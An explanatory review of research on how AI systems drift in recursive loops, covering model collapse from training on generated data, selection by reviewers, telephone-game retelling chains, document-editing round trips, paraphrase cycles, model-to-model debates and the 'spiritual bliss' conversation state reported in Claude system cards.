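When the chain also estimates a variance, the expected squared error of that estimate grows without limit if the weight on real data is at or below 1 − √((m − 1)/(m + 1)), where m is the number of generated examples. For m = 100, this threshold is only about 1 percent. Very little real data is therefore enough to keep the error from growing without limit, but much more is needed to keep the estimates close to the true values.

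Even a bounded error can stop models from improving with more data. *Context Collapse* cites a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that this can happen when as little as 0.1 percent of the data is generated. In regression, if a fraction f of the examples comes from a model whose coefficients are wrong by δ, the new coefficients will be wrong by about fδ. Adding more data in the same mixture won't reduce that error, though it may be very small when f = 0.001.

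### Pushing back without knowing which text is real

A different remedy changes the training rule. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, noticed that a fine-tuned model gives higher probabilities to its own texts than to unfamiliar ones. They therefore made training skip every token that the model already gave a probability above a threshold such as 0.9. This method doesn't require anyone to label the generated texts.

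In a six-stage test of the rule, the share of real text fell from 100 percent to about 15 percent. Models trained this way tolerated more than 2.3 times as much generated data before they collapsed.

The paper's bell-curve example also shows the weakness of this approach. In each generation, biased sampling multiplies the variance by a factor λ below 1, and ignoring the middle of the curve multiplies it by a factor η above 1. The variance holds steady only if λη equals 1. If λη is 0.98, 36 percent of the variance remains after fifty generations, and if it is 1.02, the variance grows 2.7-fold. In the paper's simulation, a threshold of 0.85 delayed collapse considerably, but one of 0.80 could make the variance explode. The two effects can cancel for a while, but they don't pull the models back toward the original distribution after they drift, as real data does.

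### Selection as a push

Developers rarely train on everything a model writes. They keep the better outputs, and this selection gives the chain a direction of its own. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, describe it with a simple formula. If a model writes a text c with probability p(c) and a reviewer accepts it with probability r(c), the accepted texts follow the distribution

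q(c) = p(c) r(c) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the next model reproduces q exactly and the reviewer's standard stays the same, then after t generations each text's probability is proportional to p(c) × r(c)ᵗ.

Small preferences therefore compound. If a reviewer accepts 60 percent of polite answers and 50 percent of blunt ones, the ratio of polite to blunt answers grows by a factor of 1.2 per generation. If a tenth of all answers are polite at first, half are polite after twelve generations and 91 percent after twenty-five.

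The logarithm of that ratio shows directed drift, moving by the same amount in every generation, while the share of polite answers approaches an attractor at 100 percent. The reviewer determines where the model ends up. As long as some answers were polite at the start, the original mixture affects only how long that takes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, a 2024 paper by Ferbach and colleagues, makes the same general point about human choices.

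Selection has no effect if r(c) is the same for all the texts a model is likely to write, because r(c) then cancels out of the formula and q equals p. Song and colleagues warn that this can happen when a model reviews its own work. As the model gets worse, its standards may also fall, until it approves nearly everything.

### Code models that train on their own programs

Song and colleagues tested the effects of selection on four open models that write computer programs. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs for a fixed set of prompts, and the experimenters fine-tuned it on 5,000 of them. Some chains had no filter. Others had an external filter, which kept programs that compiled or that met fixed limits on length and repetition. In the rest, the model filtered its own programs, either by perplexity or by whether it rated them "good" or "bad".

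The table shows the percentage of correct solutions on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems with automatic tests. For each model, it includes the external filter and the self-filter that scored best on this test after round five.

| Model | Before retraining | No filter | Best external filter | Best self-filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
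| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

Every chain ended well below its starting point. No filter type was consistently best. On a second problem set, MBPP+, two of the four models did better without a filter than with either filter in the table.

Song and colleagues attribute the decline partly to a loss of variety in the output. With a fixed filter, the formula for q implies that output concentrates on the programs most likely to be accepted. Without a filter, they argue, retraining amplifies some kinds of variation more than others, so a few kinds come to dominate. The algebra behind this second argument works only for symmetric transformations, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't prove it in general. The scores above measure correctness, so they can't show how much of the decline comes from lost variety.

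These results show that a filter preserves only the property it checks. In the fifth round of the Qwen chains, 90 percent of the programs that passed the compile filter ran without error, compared with 33 percent when there was no filter. Yet the model lost about three quarters of its score on HumanEval+. A wrong program that compiles passes the filter just as a correct one does, so r is the same for both and the filter does not push the model towards correct answers.

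Song and colleagues conclude that stable retraining needs an external check. Their theory supports this, but their results only partly do, because self-filters performed better on HumanEval+ for three of the four models. None of the filters they compared had access to correct answers. A filter that ran each program against reliable tests would push the model directly towards correctness, at least on the kinds of problems the tests cover.

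## Telephone-game experiments with language models

In a transmission chain, only the text changes, while the model's weights stay fixed. An early experiment with a chatbot reused stories that psychologists had used in transmission chains with people.

### People and ChatGPT retell the same stories

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, took material from five studies with human participants and gave it to the January 2023 version of ChatGPT. They asked the model for a shorter summary and used each summary as the next input. They ran five chains of three steps for each study and counted which details survived.

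ChatGPT tended to keep the same kinds of detail as people do. In a story about a flight to Australia, unpleasant events, such as sitting near a man with a nasty cold, outlasted pleasant ones, such as a move to business class. ChatGPT was also more likely to keep social information, threats and details that fitted gender stereotypes. It retained about 6 percentage points more of the details that fitted a stereotype than of those that went against it, but 52 points more of the warnings about a product's dangers than of other statements about the product.

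In the human study on stereotypes, details that contradicted the stereotype survived better in the early steps and lost out only later, whereas ChatGPT favoured the stereotype from the first step. Unlike the human participants, ChatGPT also preferred gossip to other social information. Acerbi and Stubbersfield trace its biases to the training text, which people wrote and chose to pass on. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of such experiments, gives the same explanation and concludes that these biases also operate in human culture outside the laboratory.

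Most of the change came in the first step and the story stayed broadly the same afterward, so a single summary would have revealed the biases. Three steps are also standard in human experiments. *From Storytelling to Facebook*, which ran 360 chains of three people each, describes that length as sufficient to show which content people prefer, but three steps are too few to show what a story eventually becomes.

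### Estimating an attractor from fifty steps

Perez and colleagues ran chains of 50 steps with six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are well behind current ones. The chains started from 20 texts, which included scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. Each chain had one of three tasks: to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it for a new text, or to continue it. They ran five chains for every combination of model, text and task, for a total of 1,800.

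One starting text was a furious message to someone who had sneered at the writer's service in Vietnam. After GPT-3.5 rephrased it 50 times, it was still about ending a friendship with someone who wouldn't apologise, but after 50 continuations instead, it had become a joyful tribute to a dead friend.

Software scored every text for toxicity (0 to 1), positivity (−1 to 1), difficulty (roughly the years of schooling a reader needs) and length. For each combination of model, task and property, Perez and colleagues then compared the 100 chains' values at the start and after 50 steps, and fitted a straight line:

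final value = I + s × initial value

This is the linear recurrence introduced earlier, with 50 rewrites as one step and the assumption that the same line also describes the next 50. The attractor is at I/(1 − s), and Perez and colleagues call 1 − s its strength. At strength 0 the chains keep all their initial differences, and at strength 1 the starting value has no effect on the result.

Suppose the line for positivity is 0.3 + 0.4 × initial value. The attractor is at 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, with a strength of 0.6. A text that starts at −0.5 reaches 0.1 after 50 rewrites, and the line predicts 0.34 after 100 and 0.44 after 150. Because the strength covers 50 rewrites, it can be high even when the pull at each rewrite is weak. For example, the slow attraction in the earlier table, with s = 0.98 per rewrite, would have a strength of 0.64.

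Attraction was stronger in looser tasks. It was 0.22 to 0.42 higher for "continue" than for "rephrase" (95 percent interval), with "take inspiration" in between. Because these tasks differ in more than looseness, Perez and colleagues also asked Llama 3 8B to make changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". Attraction again grew with the freedom allowed, except for length.

Other experiments also suggest that the instruction affects how much a text changes. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) passed texts through chains of translations and found that restrictive prompts and a low temperature reduced distortion but didn't prevent it. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) warns that telling models to pass a message on "as accurately as possible" may make the message look more stable than it would otherwise be.

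Toxicity had the strongest attractors, on average 0.24 to 0.47 stronger than those for length. Nearly all texts quickly became non-toxic, but whether they got longer or shorter depended on the model. When Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B took turns, the estimated attractor usually lay between those of the two models on their own, which is where it lies for Bayesian learners with different priors.

A model's first rewrite was often a poor guide to its later ones. In chains that took inspiration from one of the starting texts, Mistral 7B produced less toxic text than Llama 3 8B at the first step, but by the ninth step Llama's text was much less toxic than Mistral's. In most combinations, the distribution of scores kept moving further from where it was after one step, especially in the two looser tasks.

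### What the fitted line can miss

All 72 combinations of model, task and property met the method's criterion for an attractor, which is a slope between −1 and 1. This is weaker evidence of attraction than it seems, because several other things also push the slope below 1.

Measurement error can create the appearance of an attractor. Suppose that 50 rewrites leave the real positivity of every text unchanged, but a fifth of the variation in the initial scores comes from quirks of wording that the first paraphrase removes. The fitted slope is then 0.8, which the method interprets as an attractor of strength 0.2 at the average of the starting texts. Perez and colleagues picked texts to cover the whole range of measured scores, so some of the extreme scores were probably due partly to such quirks. The limits of a scale have a similar effect, because a text with a toxicity score near 1 can hardly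 score higher.

Chains that followed a pure random walk would give a slope above 1 about half the time, so 72 slopes below 1 are still good evidence that most cases involved something other than a random walk. But they don't show that each combination has a resting point.

A more serious problem is that a line describes only the average outcome. For both Llama 3 models, the positivity scores clustered around two separate values. If half of all chains ended at 0.9 and half at −0.9, whatever their starting text, the slope would be 0 and the method would place an attractor of maximum strength at 0, where no chain ended. Perez and colleagues found a lower positivity attractor for Llama 3 8B than for four of the other five models. That could mean its chains settle at a lower level, or only that more of them went to the lower of the two values.

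Sudden jumps also don't fit a straight line. In one chain of continuations about the board game xiangqi, Mistral 7B wrote 12 hashtags at one step and 283 at the next. By step 45, the text was little more than hashtags with short descriptions. Perez and colleagues removed the hashtags before their main analysis and discussed them separately.

To check their estimates, they predicted the attractors from the first 10 steps and compared them by eye with the texts after 50 steps. The scores had moved in the predicted directions, which supports using the method to predict direction. Confirming an attractor's position would require chains that start on both sides of it and converge close to it. Toxicity comes closest to meeting this standard because its final scores form a narrow peak near zero, but toxicity scores can't be negative, so chains can approach zero only from above.

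### A news story after a hundred retellings

Ghafouri and Ferrara used a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and longer chains. Their 195-word story about library renovations contained 26 facts and other details they could track, such as names, sums, quotations and hedges. After 100 steps, an average of 8.8 remained, in a text of about 50 words. Nearly all the loss occurred in the first 20 steps.

The town's name survived in every chain, and sums of money and quantities also tended to survive. The city council was still mentioned in half of the chains, dates survived 35 percent of the time, and the council's 6–3 vote remained in 30 percent of chains. Percentages, quotations, claims and hedges mostly disappeared, half of them within one to three steps. A reader of the final version would know what was happening and where, but would have little basis for judging how reliable the story was.

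Ghafouri and Ferrara call the plateau of about nine details a stable attractor. They have shown that it is stable, but all of their chains started with 26 details and fell to it. The model is told to give the important parts, and a lost detail can return only if the model invents it, so a story that began with five details would probably not grow to nine. The plateau looks more like the endpoint in the lower-casing example. Chance also affects which details survive, since some chains kept the city council and others with the same text and instruction dropped it.

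Whether a detail survives can depend on what else is in the text. In another experiment, Gemini relayed a text with two strong and two weak arguments about a policy. After 100 steps, 25 percent of the strong arguments' key terms remained, compared with 14 percent for the weak arguments. When Gemini relayed each argument separately, most of this advantage disappeared, and on one of the two topics the weak arguments kept slightly more of their key terms. Arguments for and against the policies survived about equally well.

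### How common is the common default?

Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that texts that differ in certainty, emotion and balance all move towards a shared default. Their evidence is strongest for certainty. They wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to claiming "mathematical fact", and ran 100 chains from each. The versions' average certainty scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, began between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 steps, they were all within 0.6 points of each other, around 4.4.

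The scores converged from both sides, as expected with an attractor, which the news story couldn't show. The individual chains also clustered near the average, with a standard deviation of about 0.55 points, inferred from the reported effect size. Some of the initial difference remained, as the more assertive half of the versions still scored 0.25 points higher. If the pull was the same at every step, the narrowing of the range implies s ≈ 0.98 and a half-life of about 33 steps.

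Chains of people converge in a similar way. Meylan and colleagues analysed a telephone game with spoken sentences that initially had very different probabilities according to standard language models. Within 25 generations, the variance between groups of chains fell to less than a quarter of its initial value, and to about a tenth for some of the models. Gemini's chains lost 98.5 percent of the variance in certainty, but they were four times as long and certainty is a different quantity from probability, so these figures don't show that language models converge more strongly than people.

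The results for emotion are less clear. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five versions of a post about a new job and had another language model rate each version's emotional intensity from 1 to 7.

| Version | Intensity at the start | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Low | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Medium | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| High | 5.1 | 1.5 |
| Very high | 6.8 | 3.7 |

Every version became calmer, but they didn't converge on the same intensity. The post that started as the second most intense ended up calmer than the one that started as the second calmest, and the highest and lowest averages were still 2.6 points apart. Average intensity fell quickly in the first ten steps and then levelled off at just over 2, so more steps would probably not have closed the gap soon. The process seems to make posts calmer in general, to a level that depends on the text.

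For balance, the chains split into two groups, which the average doesn't show. The starting text described three views on data privacy and who holds them. After 100 steps, an average of 0.9 of the three views remained, and many texts presented the issue as a framework with pillars or principles. A language model rated how far each text had moved toward such a framework, from 1 to 5. The average rose from 1.33 to 3.29, with a final standard deviation of 1.88. The largest standard deviation possible with that final average is 1.98, which would require every text to score either 1 or 5. Most chains must therefore have ended near one extreme or the other rather than near the average, as with Llama 3's positivity, and somewhat more than half ended at the framework end.

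After 100 steps, about 90 percent or more of the posts that expressed anger, anxiety or joy still expressed mainly that emotion. Only 4 percent of the posts that expressed disgust still did, and most had become hopeful. This shift seems to conflict with ChatGPT's tendency to keep negative details. The reason may be that Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which events stayed in a story, while Ghafouri and Ferrara measured the tone of posts, and a summary can keep negative events but describe them more calmly. The studies also used different models and instructions, so a change between generations of models could also explain the difference.

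After a hundred steps, Ghafouri and Ferrara asked Gemini to share the text with a human reader instead of another AI agent. The proportion of anxious posts that still sounded mainly anxious dropped from 96 to 27 percent, and most of the others became hopeful. For angry posts, the proportion that still sounded mainly angry dropped from 94 to 59 percent. Where a chain settles therefore depends on both the model and its instruction, and text that appears stable under one instruction may change immediately under another.

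### What human readers noticed

Ghafouri and Ferrara recruited about 200 people for each of the five topics. Some read the original text, and others read a version that had gone through 100 steps and then been rewritten with the instruction to address a human.

Readers of the original news story answered 81 percent of the factual questions correctly, compared with 42 percent for readers of the relayed story. Most readers of the relayed story knew the size of the investment and the level of public support, but only 2 percent knew how many jobs the project would create and 1 percent knew which councilman had opposed it. They rated the story as less informative than readers of the original did, but their support for the project was about the same.

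Readers found the relayed versions of the sweetener texts more credible than the originals, whether the original was tentative or assertive. On a 7-point scale, average credibility rose from 3.8 to 4.4 for the tentative text and from 3.4 to 4.3 for the assertive one. Readers also found the level of confidence more appropriate in the relayed versions, although the models in the chain had no access to evidence that could have justified a change.

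Relaying improved some of readers' impressions but worsened others. In the text about a controversial campus speaker, ratings for fairness to both sides fell from 6.5 to 4.5, and readers became less sure of their own position. Relayed personal posts seemed less genuine. Readers noticed the loss of balance and feeling but not the change in how certain the texts sounded, which is the change most likely to mislead them.

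### Editing a document and changing it back

A relayed story has no correct final version, so it is hard to tell damage from sensible shortening. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, avoided this problem by using edits that a second instruction reverses. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them in date order in a new session. A perfect model would return the original. A program written for each type of document compares the result with the original and scores it out of 100.

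Laban and colleagues tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, with ten such round trips, or 20 edits, per chain.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

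The last rows of the table support Perez and colleagues' finding about short tests. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were level after two edits but 16 points apart after twenty. Models have improved quickly, with only 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4, so the newest models probably lose less than these did.

Laban and colleagues continued to 100 edits with four of the models. GPT 5.4 lost about 27 points in the first 20 edits and another 14 in the next 80, so the loss slowed but didn't stop, even though the same few edits kept recurring. Gemini's news story, by contrast, had largely stopped losing details after 20 steps. One likely reason is that a relayed text shrinks until it is easy to repeat, while each edit in Laban's experiment requires the model to take apart and rebuild the whole document.

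Individual chains often went through several round trips almost unharmed and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in one. These sudden losses account for about 80 percent of the total damage, although the averages suggest steady erosion. In 45 percent of GPT 5.4's chains, no such loss occurred in the first 20 edits. Finding a document intact after five edits is therefore little evidence that it will survive the sixth.

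The type of document mattered too. On Python programs, 17 of the 19 models still scored at least 98 after 20 edits, so repetition alone doesn't cause the damage. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it, which is harder to spot.

These scores measure only the distance from the original, not whether damaged documents come to resemble each other, so they can't reveal an attractor.

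### Loops of pictures and captions

In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) had one model draw a picture from a text and another describe the picture in at most 50 words. The description then became the next prompt. They ran 100 starting prompts, chosen to be as different as possible, for 100 rounds at each of seven temperatures. Their main finding was that the endpoints of these runs resembled one another.

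One chain began with a prime minister studying strategy documents. Later pictures showed people reading in a library, then the library's architecture, and finally a luxurious red room. Other chains ended with stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals or city streets at night. Hintze and colleagues sorted the 700 endpoints into 12 groups and called the result "visual elevator music". The groups contained endpoints from different temperatures, so randomness in the descriptions had little effect on which motifs appeared.

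The 12 groups may not be distinct, because the sorting method divides any set of points into groups, whether or not there are gaps between them. The distance from the starting prompt doesn't show whether the chains converged either. It rose quickly and levelled off at about 0.85, close to the average distance of 0.90 between two starting prompts, but a chain that wandered at random would also level off there once its text had become unrelated to the original. The better evidence of convergence is that the same few motifs kept appearing from such different starts, though the instruction to use "vivid, artistic terms" may have favoured dramatic scenery.

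Hintze and colleagues also tried 16 combinations of four image generators and four models that describe the images in words. The choice of describing model explained 14 percent of the variation in how much the text changed per round, and the choice of image generator explained almost none.

*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) reports that a similar loop stabilises within a few rounds, on the grounds that each picture soon closely resembles the one before. This is weak evidence of stability, because small changes can still add up. In Hintze and colleagues' loops, the descriptions kept changing noticeably from round to round after the overall distance had levelled off.

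Even 100 rounds may be too few to show where a loop settles. Hintze and colleagues ran some loops for up to 1,000 rounds. Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them* reports that the pictures became consistent after about 100 rounds, but that some loops suddenly switched to a different generic motif several hundred rounds later.

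## Fixed points, cycles and how hard they are to leave

A loop that seems to have settled, as the picture loops did, may still change later. How long it stays settled depends on the kind of state it has reached and on how large a disturbance it takes to push it out of that state.

The simplest kind is a *fixed point*, a text that comes back unchanged. *Cyclic linguistic attractors?* (2026), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, gives an example. Google Translate repeatedly translated two sentences from a news story about President Trump firing Attorney General Pam Bondi into French and back into English. After one round trip Trump had "dismissed" Bondi, and after two he had "relieved" her of her duties. The third round trip changed nothing, and later ones won't either if the program always translates a given text the same way.

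If each translation counts as one step, this loop is a cycle of two, in which a French text and an English text translate into each other. Whether a loop ends at a fixed point or in a cycle can therefore depend on what counts as a step. Benjamin Geer, a reader of the post, cautioned that news prose is formulaic and has standard equivalents in many languages. A poem might take much longer to settle.

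### Paraphrases that alternate

A loop can also alternate between two wordings when every step has the same instruction. Wang and colleagues had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times in a row. One sentence was about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate. GPT-4o mini's seventh version begins "In this way" and calls the filibuster a "safeguard". The eighth begins "In this manner" and calls it a "protection". The ninth returns to "In this way" and "safeguard", and differs from the seventh by a single word.

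To measure this, Wang and colleagues compared each version with the one two rounds earlier:

τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

Here Tᵢ is the text after round i, and d is roughly the share of characters that must change to turn one text into the other. Perfect alternation gives τ = 1, but so does a text that has stopped changing, so τ alone can't distinguish a cycle from a fixed point. The scores included 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.83 for GPT-4o mini and 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B. The evidence for a cycle is that, when all the rounds were compared, even-numbered versions resembled each other, as did odd-numbered ones, and the two groups differed.

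Wang and colleagues explain the cycle by noting that paraphrasing is reversible, so if B is a paraphrase of A, A is a paraphrase of B. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model always writes the most likely wording that differs from its input. If A is the most likely wording overall and B the second most likely, the model rewrites A as B, and rewrites B and every other wording as A. By the same reasoning, the model should cycle through three wordings if each new version must differ from the last two. Wang and colleagues found such a cycle when they also gave the model the version before the current one.

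Perplexity measurements support this account. At first, the model could predict a new version from the old one much more easily than the reverse. Over the rounds, both predictions became easier and the gap between them closed, as expected if each rewrite reverses the previous one.

A loop must eventually repeat itself if the same text always produces the same next text and the number of possible texts is finite, but the cycle could be very long. If each of a million wordings led to another one picked at random, the average cycle would have about 600 steps. A cycle of two that appears within 15 rounds therefore needs a further explanation, such as reversibility.

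In the paraphrase experiments, each meaning has its own basin. The filibuster sentence keeps its meaning and ends in its own pair of wordings, and a sentence about the weather would end in another. Gemini's rewrites of the sweetener texts, by contrast, approached a similar level of certainty from every starting version. Both results are possible because a chain can keep its own subject while its style moves towards a level that many chains share, so the number of basins depends on which property of the text a researcher measures.

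### Why higher temperature doesn't remove the cycle

When Wang and colleagues raised the temperature, successive versions differed more but still alternated. One reason may be that a higher temperature doesn't change which token is most likely, so the versions would vary more but around the same likely wordings. At even higher temperatures, the model wrote nonsense.

The procedure also removed much of the randomness, because in each round the program passed on the most probable of ten candidates the model wrote. When the program picked a candidate at random instead, the versions repeated less and lost little meaning. Some of the cycle's strength therefore comes from the selection rule, much as learners who always pick the likeliest hypothesis exaggerate a slight preference.

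Neither a random choice among four prompts nor a rotation of four models broke the cycle. Llama 3 8B also predicted the other models' later paraphrases better than their earlier ones, which suggests that different models tend towards similar wordings.

Other changes weakened the alternation, as these results for whole paragraphs show:

| Change | τ without it | τ with it |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt that demands varied grammar and syntax | 0.80 | 0.67 |
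| Replacing 5 percent of the text with synonyms each round | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Inserting or deleting 5 percent at random each round | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Swapping words in 5 percent of the text each round | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Replacing words with synonyms disrupts the loop least, probably because after the first round the models mostly swap synonyms anyway and can easily swap them back. Even at τ = 0.67, versions two rounds apart differ by 0.33 on average, about half as much as a text and its direct paraphrase. But the experimenters made new edits in every round, so part of the drop in τ may just reflect the edits themselves. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether a loop would return after a single disturbance.

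### Disturbing a loop once

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, tested whether inserting a passage into a loop changes where it ends up. At each of 30 steps, GPT-4o mini saw the last 12,000 characters of a text and wrote a continuation, which a program added to the end. At one step, the program also inserted a passage of 5 to 400 tokens, written to fit in with the rest. Kaplanski used embeddings to sort the texts into clusters and checked whether the disturbed run ended in the same cluster as an undisturbed run from the same prompt.

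Even without a disturbance, two runs ended in different clusters about 35 percent of the time because of random sampling. Kaplanski calls this rate the *stochastic floor*. If there were only two clusters, each run would have a 77 percent chance of ending in one and a 23 percent chance of ending in the other, since 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 ≈ 0.35. The prompt would then favour one cluster without determining the outcome. Some of the disagreement may also be an artefact of the sorting, as with the groups of picture motifs, because two very similar texts can fall on opposite sides of a cluster boundary.

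An insertion of about 40 tokens, or two sentences, raised the rate of disagreement to about half. With longer insertions, the rate levelled off at 67 percent. An experimenter who didn't measure the floor might attribute all 67 percentage points to the insertion, which accounts for at most 32.

Most of these moves didn't last. After a 400-token insertion, 36 percent of the loops left their cluster at once and were still outside it at the end, though some might have left anyway. Only about 16 percent were still in the cluster the insertion had moved them to, and longer insertions hardly changed that figure.

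Lasting departures became common only when the model could see the full history. About half of the loops then left for good after a 400-token insertion, and 75 to 80 percent did after a 1,500-token one. This is weaker evidence of a second basin than it seems, because the inserted passage stays in the input and can influence every later step, like the constant push b in the earlier equation, which moves the attractor. When memory is limited, the passage has usually dropped out before the end, so those runs show what the loop does once the disturbance is gone.

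The memory rule matters even more in loops that keep only the latest output, as transmission chains do. Replacing the current text with an inserted passage moves nearly every such loop, but only because the passage acts as a new starting text. When Kaplanski added the passage to the model's input for one step without replacing the text, 12 to 32 percent of the loops ended in a different cluster from their matched, undisturbed loops.

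Kaplanski's results come mainly from one small model, with some checks on another from the same company, so the percentages may not apply to larger models. But any experiment of this kind needs its own baseline for how often runs diverge by chance, because random sampling always separates some runs.

### Debates between models

When two models talk to each other, both can see every earlier message. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had seven models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one message per turn. Either two copies of the same model (*self-play*) or two different models (mixed debates) took opposite sides. Ko and Geiping embedded each message and subtracted the average embedding for its topic, which left mainly differences in how the models argued.

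Self-play debates from different models started out similar, then moved apart as each model approached its own region. Rerunning some debates with different random seeds led to similar regions. The models also moved apart when both copies had a neutral role instead of a side to defend, so the patterns don't depend on the debate format alone.

Ko and Geiping also report a separation score, which is less convincing. It divides the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's own endpoints, and they treat a value above 1 as a sign of separate basins. But the average squared distance between models A and B always equals

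spread of A + spread of B + (distance between their centres)²

so the score is above 1 even for two models that end in exactly the same region. If their spreads are also equal, it is 2. Four of the eight models in the published table score below 2. The repeated runs are therefore better evidence that each model has its own pattern.

In mixed debates, the two models usually ended closer together than their self-play endpoints were. The distance shrank by 24 percent on average across 17 pairs. It shrank by 68 percent for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, and hardly changed for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash.

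To find out which model had moved, Ko and Geiping calculated how far each one went towards its partner:

α = (m − a)·(b − a) / |b − a|²

Here a is the model's own self-play endpoint, b is its partner's, and m is where the model ended in the mixed debate. At α = 0 the model hasn't moved towards its partner's endpoint, and at α = 1 it has reached it. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average α, 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, 0.67.

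Chance alone makes α positive. If a model's self-play debate ends in an unusual place, its next debate will probably end in a more typical one, and on average this looks like a move towards the partner. If the endpoints of a model's repeated debates scattered as widely as the distance between the two models' centres, a model that ignored its partner would still have an average α of about a third. Claude Haiku may therefore have hardly moved towards its partner.

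The difference between two partners' values is more reliable than either value alone, because chance inflates both. Claude Haiku pulled each of its five partners toward itself more than they pulled it, although the difference was tiny with Qwen 3.5. The evidence that GPT-4.1 nano is unusually easy to move is much weaker, because the published list of pairs includes only one debate partner for it, GPT-4o mini.

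The models also moved sideways, towards neither partner's self-play endpoint, typically by about 0.8 times the distance between those endpoints. Part of this movement must again be random scatter, but the result of a mixed debate is clearly not just an average of two self-play debates.

### Attractors of style and of stance

Another language model rated the debates for eight conversational traits. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model, averaging 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for Qwen 3.5. Models paired with Claude Haiku also did this more than they had in self-play. GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini Flash Lite had a similar effect on their partners' flattery. A style can therefore spread from one model to another within a conversation, without any training.

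After every turn, each model filled in a questionnaire about the topic, which scored its stance from 1 to 5. When the copies had neutral roles, each model settled at its own level and didn't become steadily more extreme. Grok was more supportive of the statements, and Claude Haiku settled below the midpoint. In mixed debates, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral from either side. Some GPT models that had to oppose a statement came to support it, while Grok stayed strongly supportive.

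Two of Grok's debaters could also sound increasingly alike while still holding different positions. Convergence in style is therefore poor evidence of convergence in opinion, and an embedding may reflect style far more clearly than opinion. The questionnaires measure only stated opinions.

### The "spiritual bliss" state

The best-known attractor in model conversations comes from Claude Opus 4. Anthropic described it in May 2025 in the model's system card, a report on its pre-release tests. Anthropic connected two copies of the model, gave them an open-ended prompt such as "You have complete freedom", and let them talk.

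In 90 to 100 percent of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or empty messages. The word "consciousness" appeared in every one of 200 conversations of 30 turns each, 96 times on average. Anthropic called the pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had emerged without intentional training.

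Conversations with similar opening prompts might be expected to turn out alike, so Anthropic's safety audits are stronger evidence of an attractor. In the audits, the model had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, and about 13 percent of the conversations still reached the state within 50 turns. One began with plans for a criminal network on the dark web and ended in phrases that resemble Zen Buddhism.

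The cause remains uncertain. Ko and Geiping mention the writer Scott Alexander's suggestion that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tendencies. In the earlier equation, that would be a small push at every turn, or an s above 1, until the messages can hardly become more extreme.

The state at turn 30 also depended on whether the copies could end the conversation. When they could, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but typically stopped before the spiritual phase.

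Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 reports that spiritual statements were rare in a new set of audits, with no clear change from Opus 4. However, Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that Opus 4.1 reached the bliss state 32 percent of the time in open-ended conversations between two copies. How often a model reaches an attractor can therefore depend heavily on the kind of conversation.

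The April 2026 card covers 200 such conversations for each of several models. The bliss state is absent from the 4.5 generation onwards, but other endings took its place:

| Model | A common ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57 percent |
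| Claude Mythos Preview | Circular talk about being unable to end the conversation | 55 percent |

Each model has several possible endings, since none of these accounts for all of its conversations. The topics changed too, with consciousness dominating 72 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but fewer than 5 percent of those by Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on uncertainty, often about its own experience. Mythos Preview's endings again reflect the rules, because two copies that must produce 30 turns can't stop after saying goodbye. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no section on such conversations.

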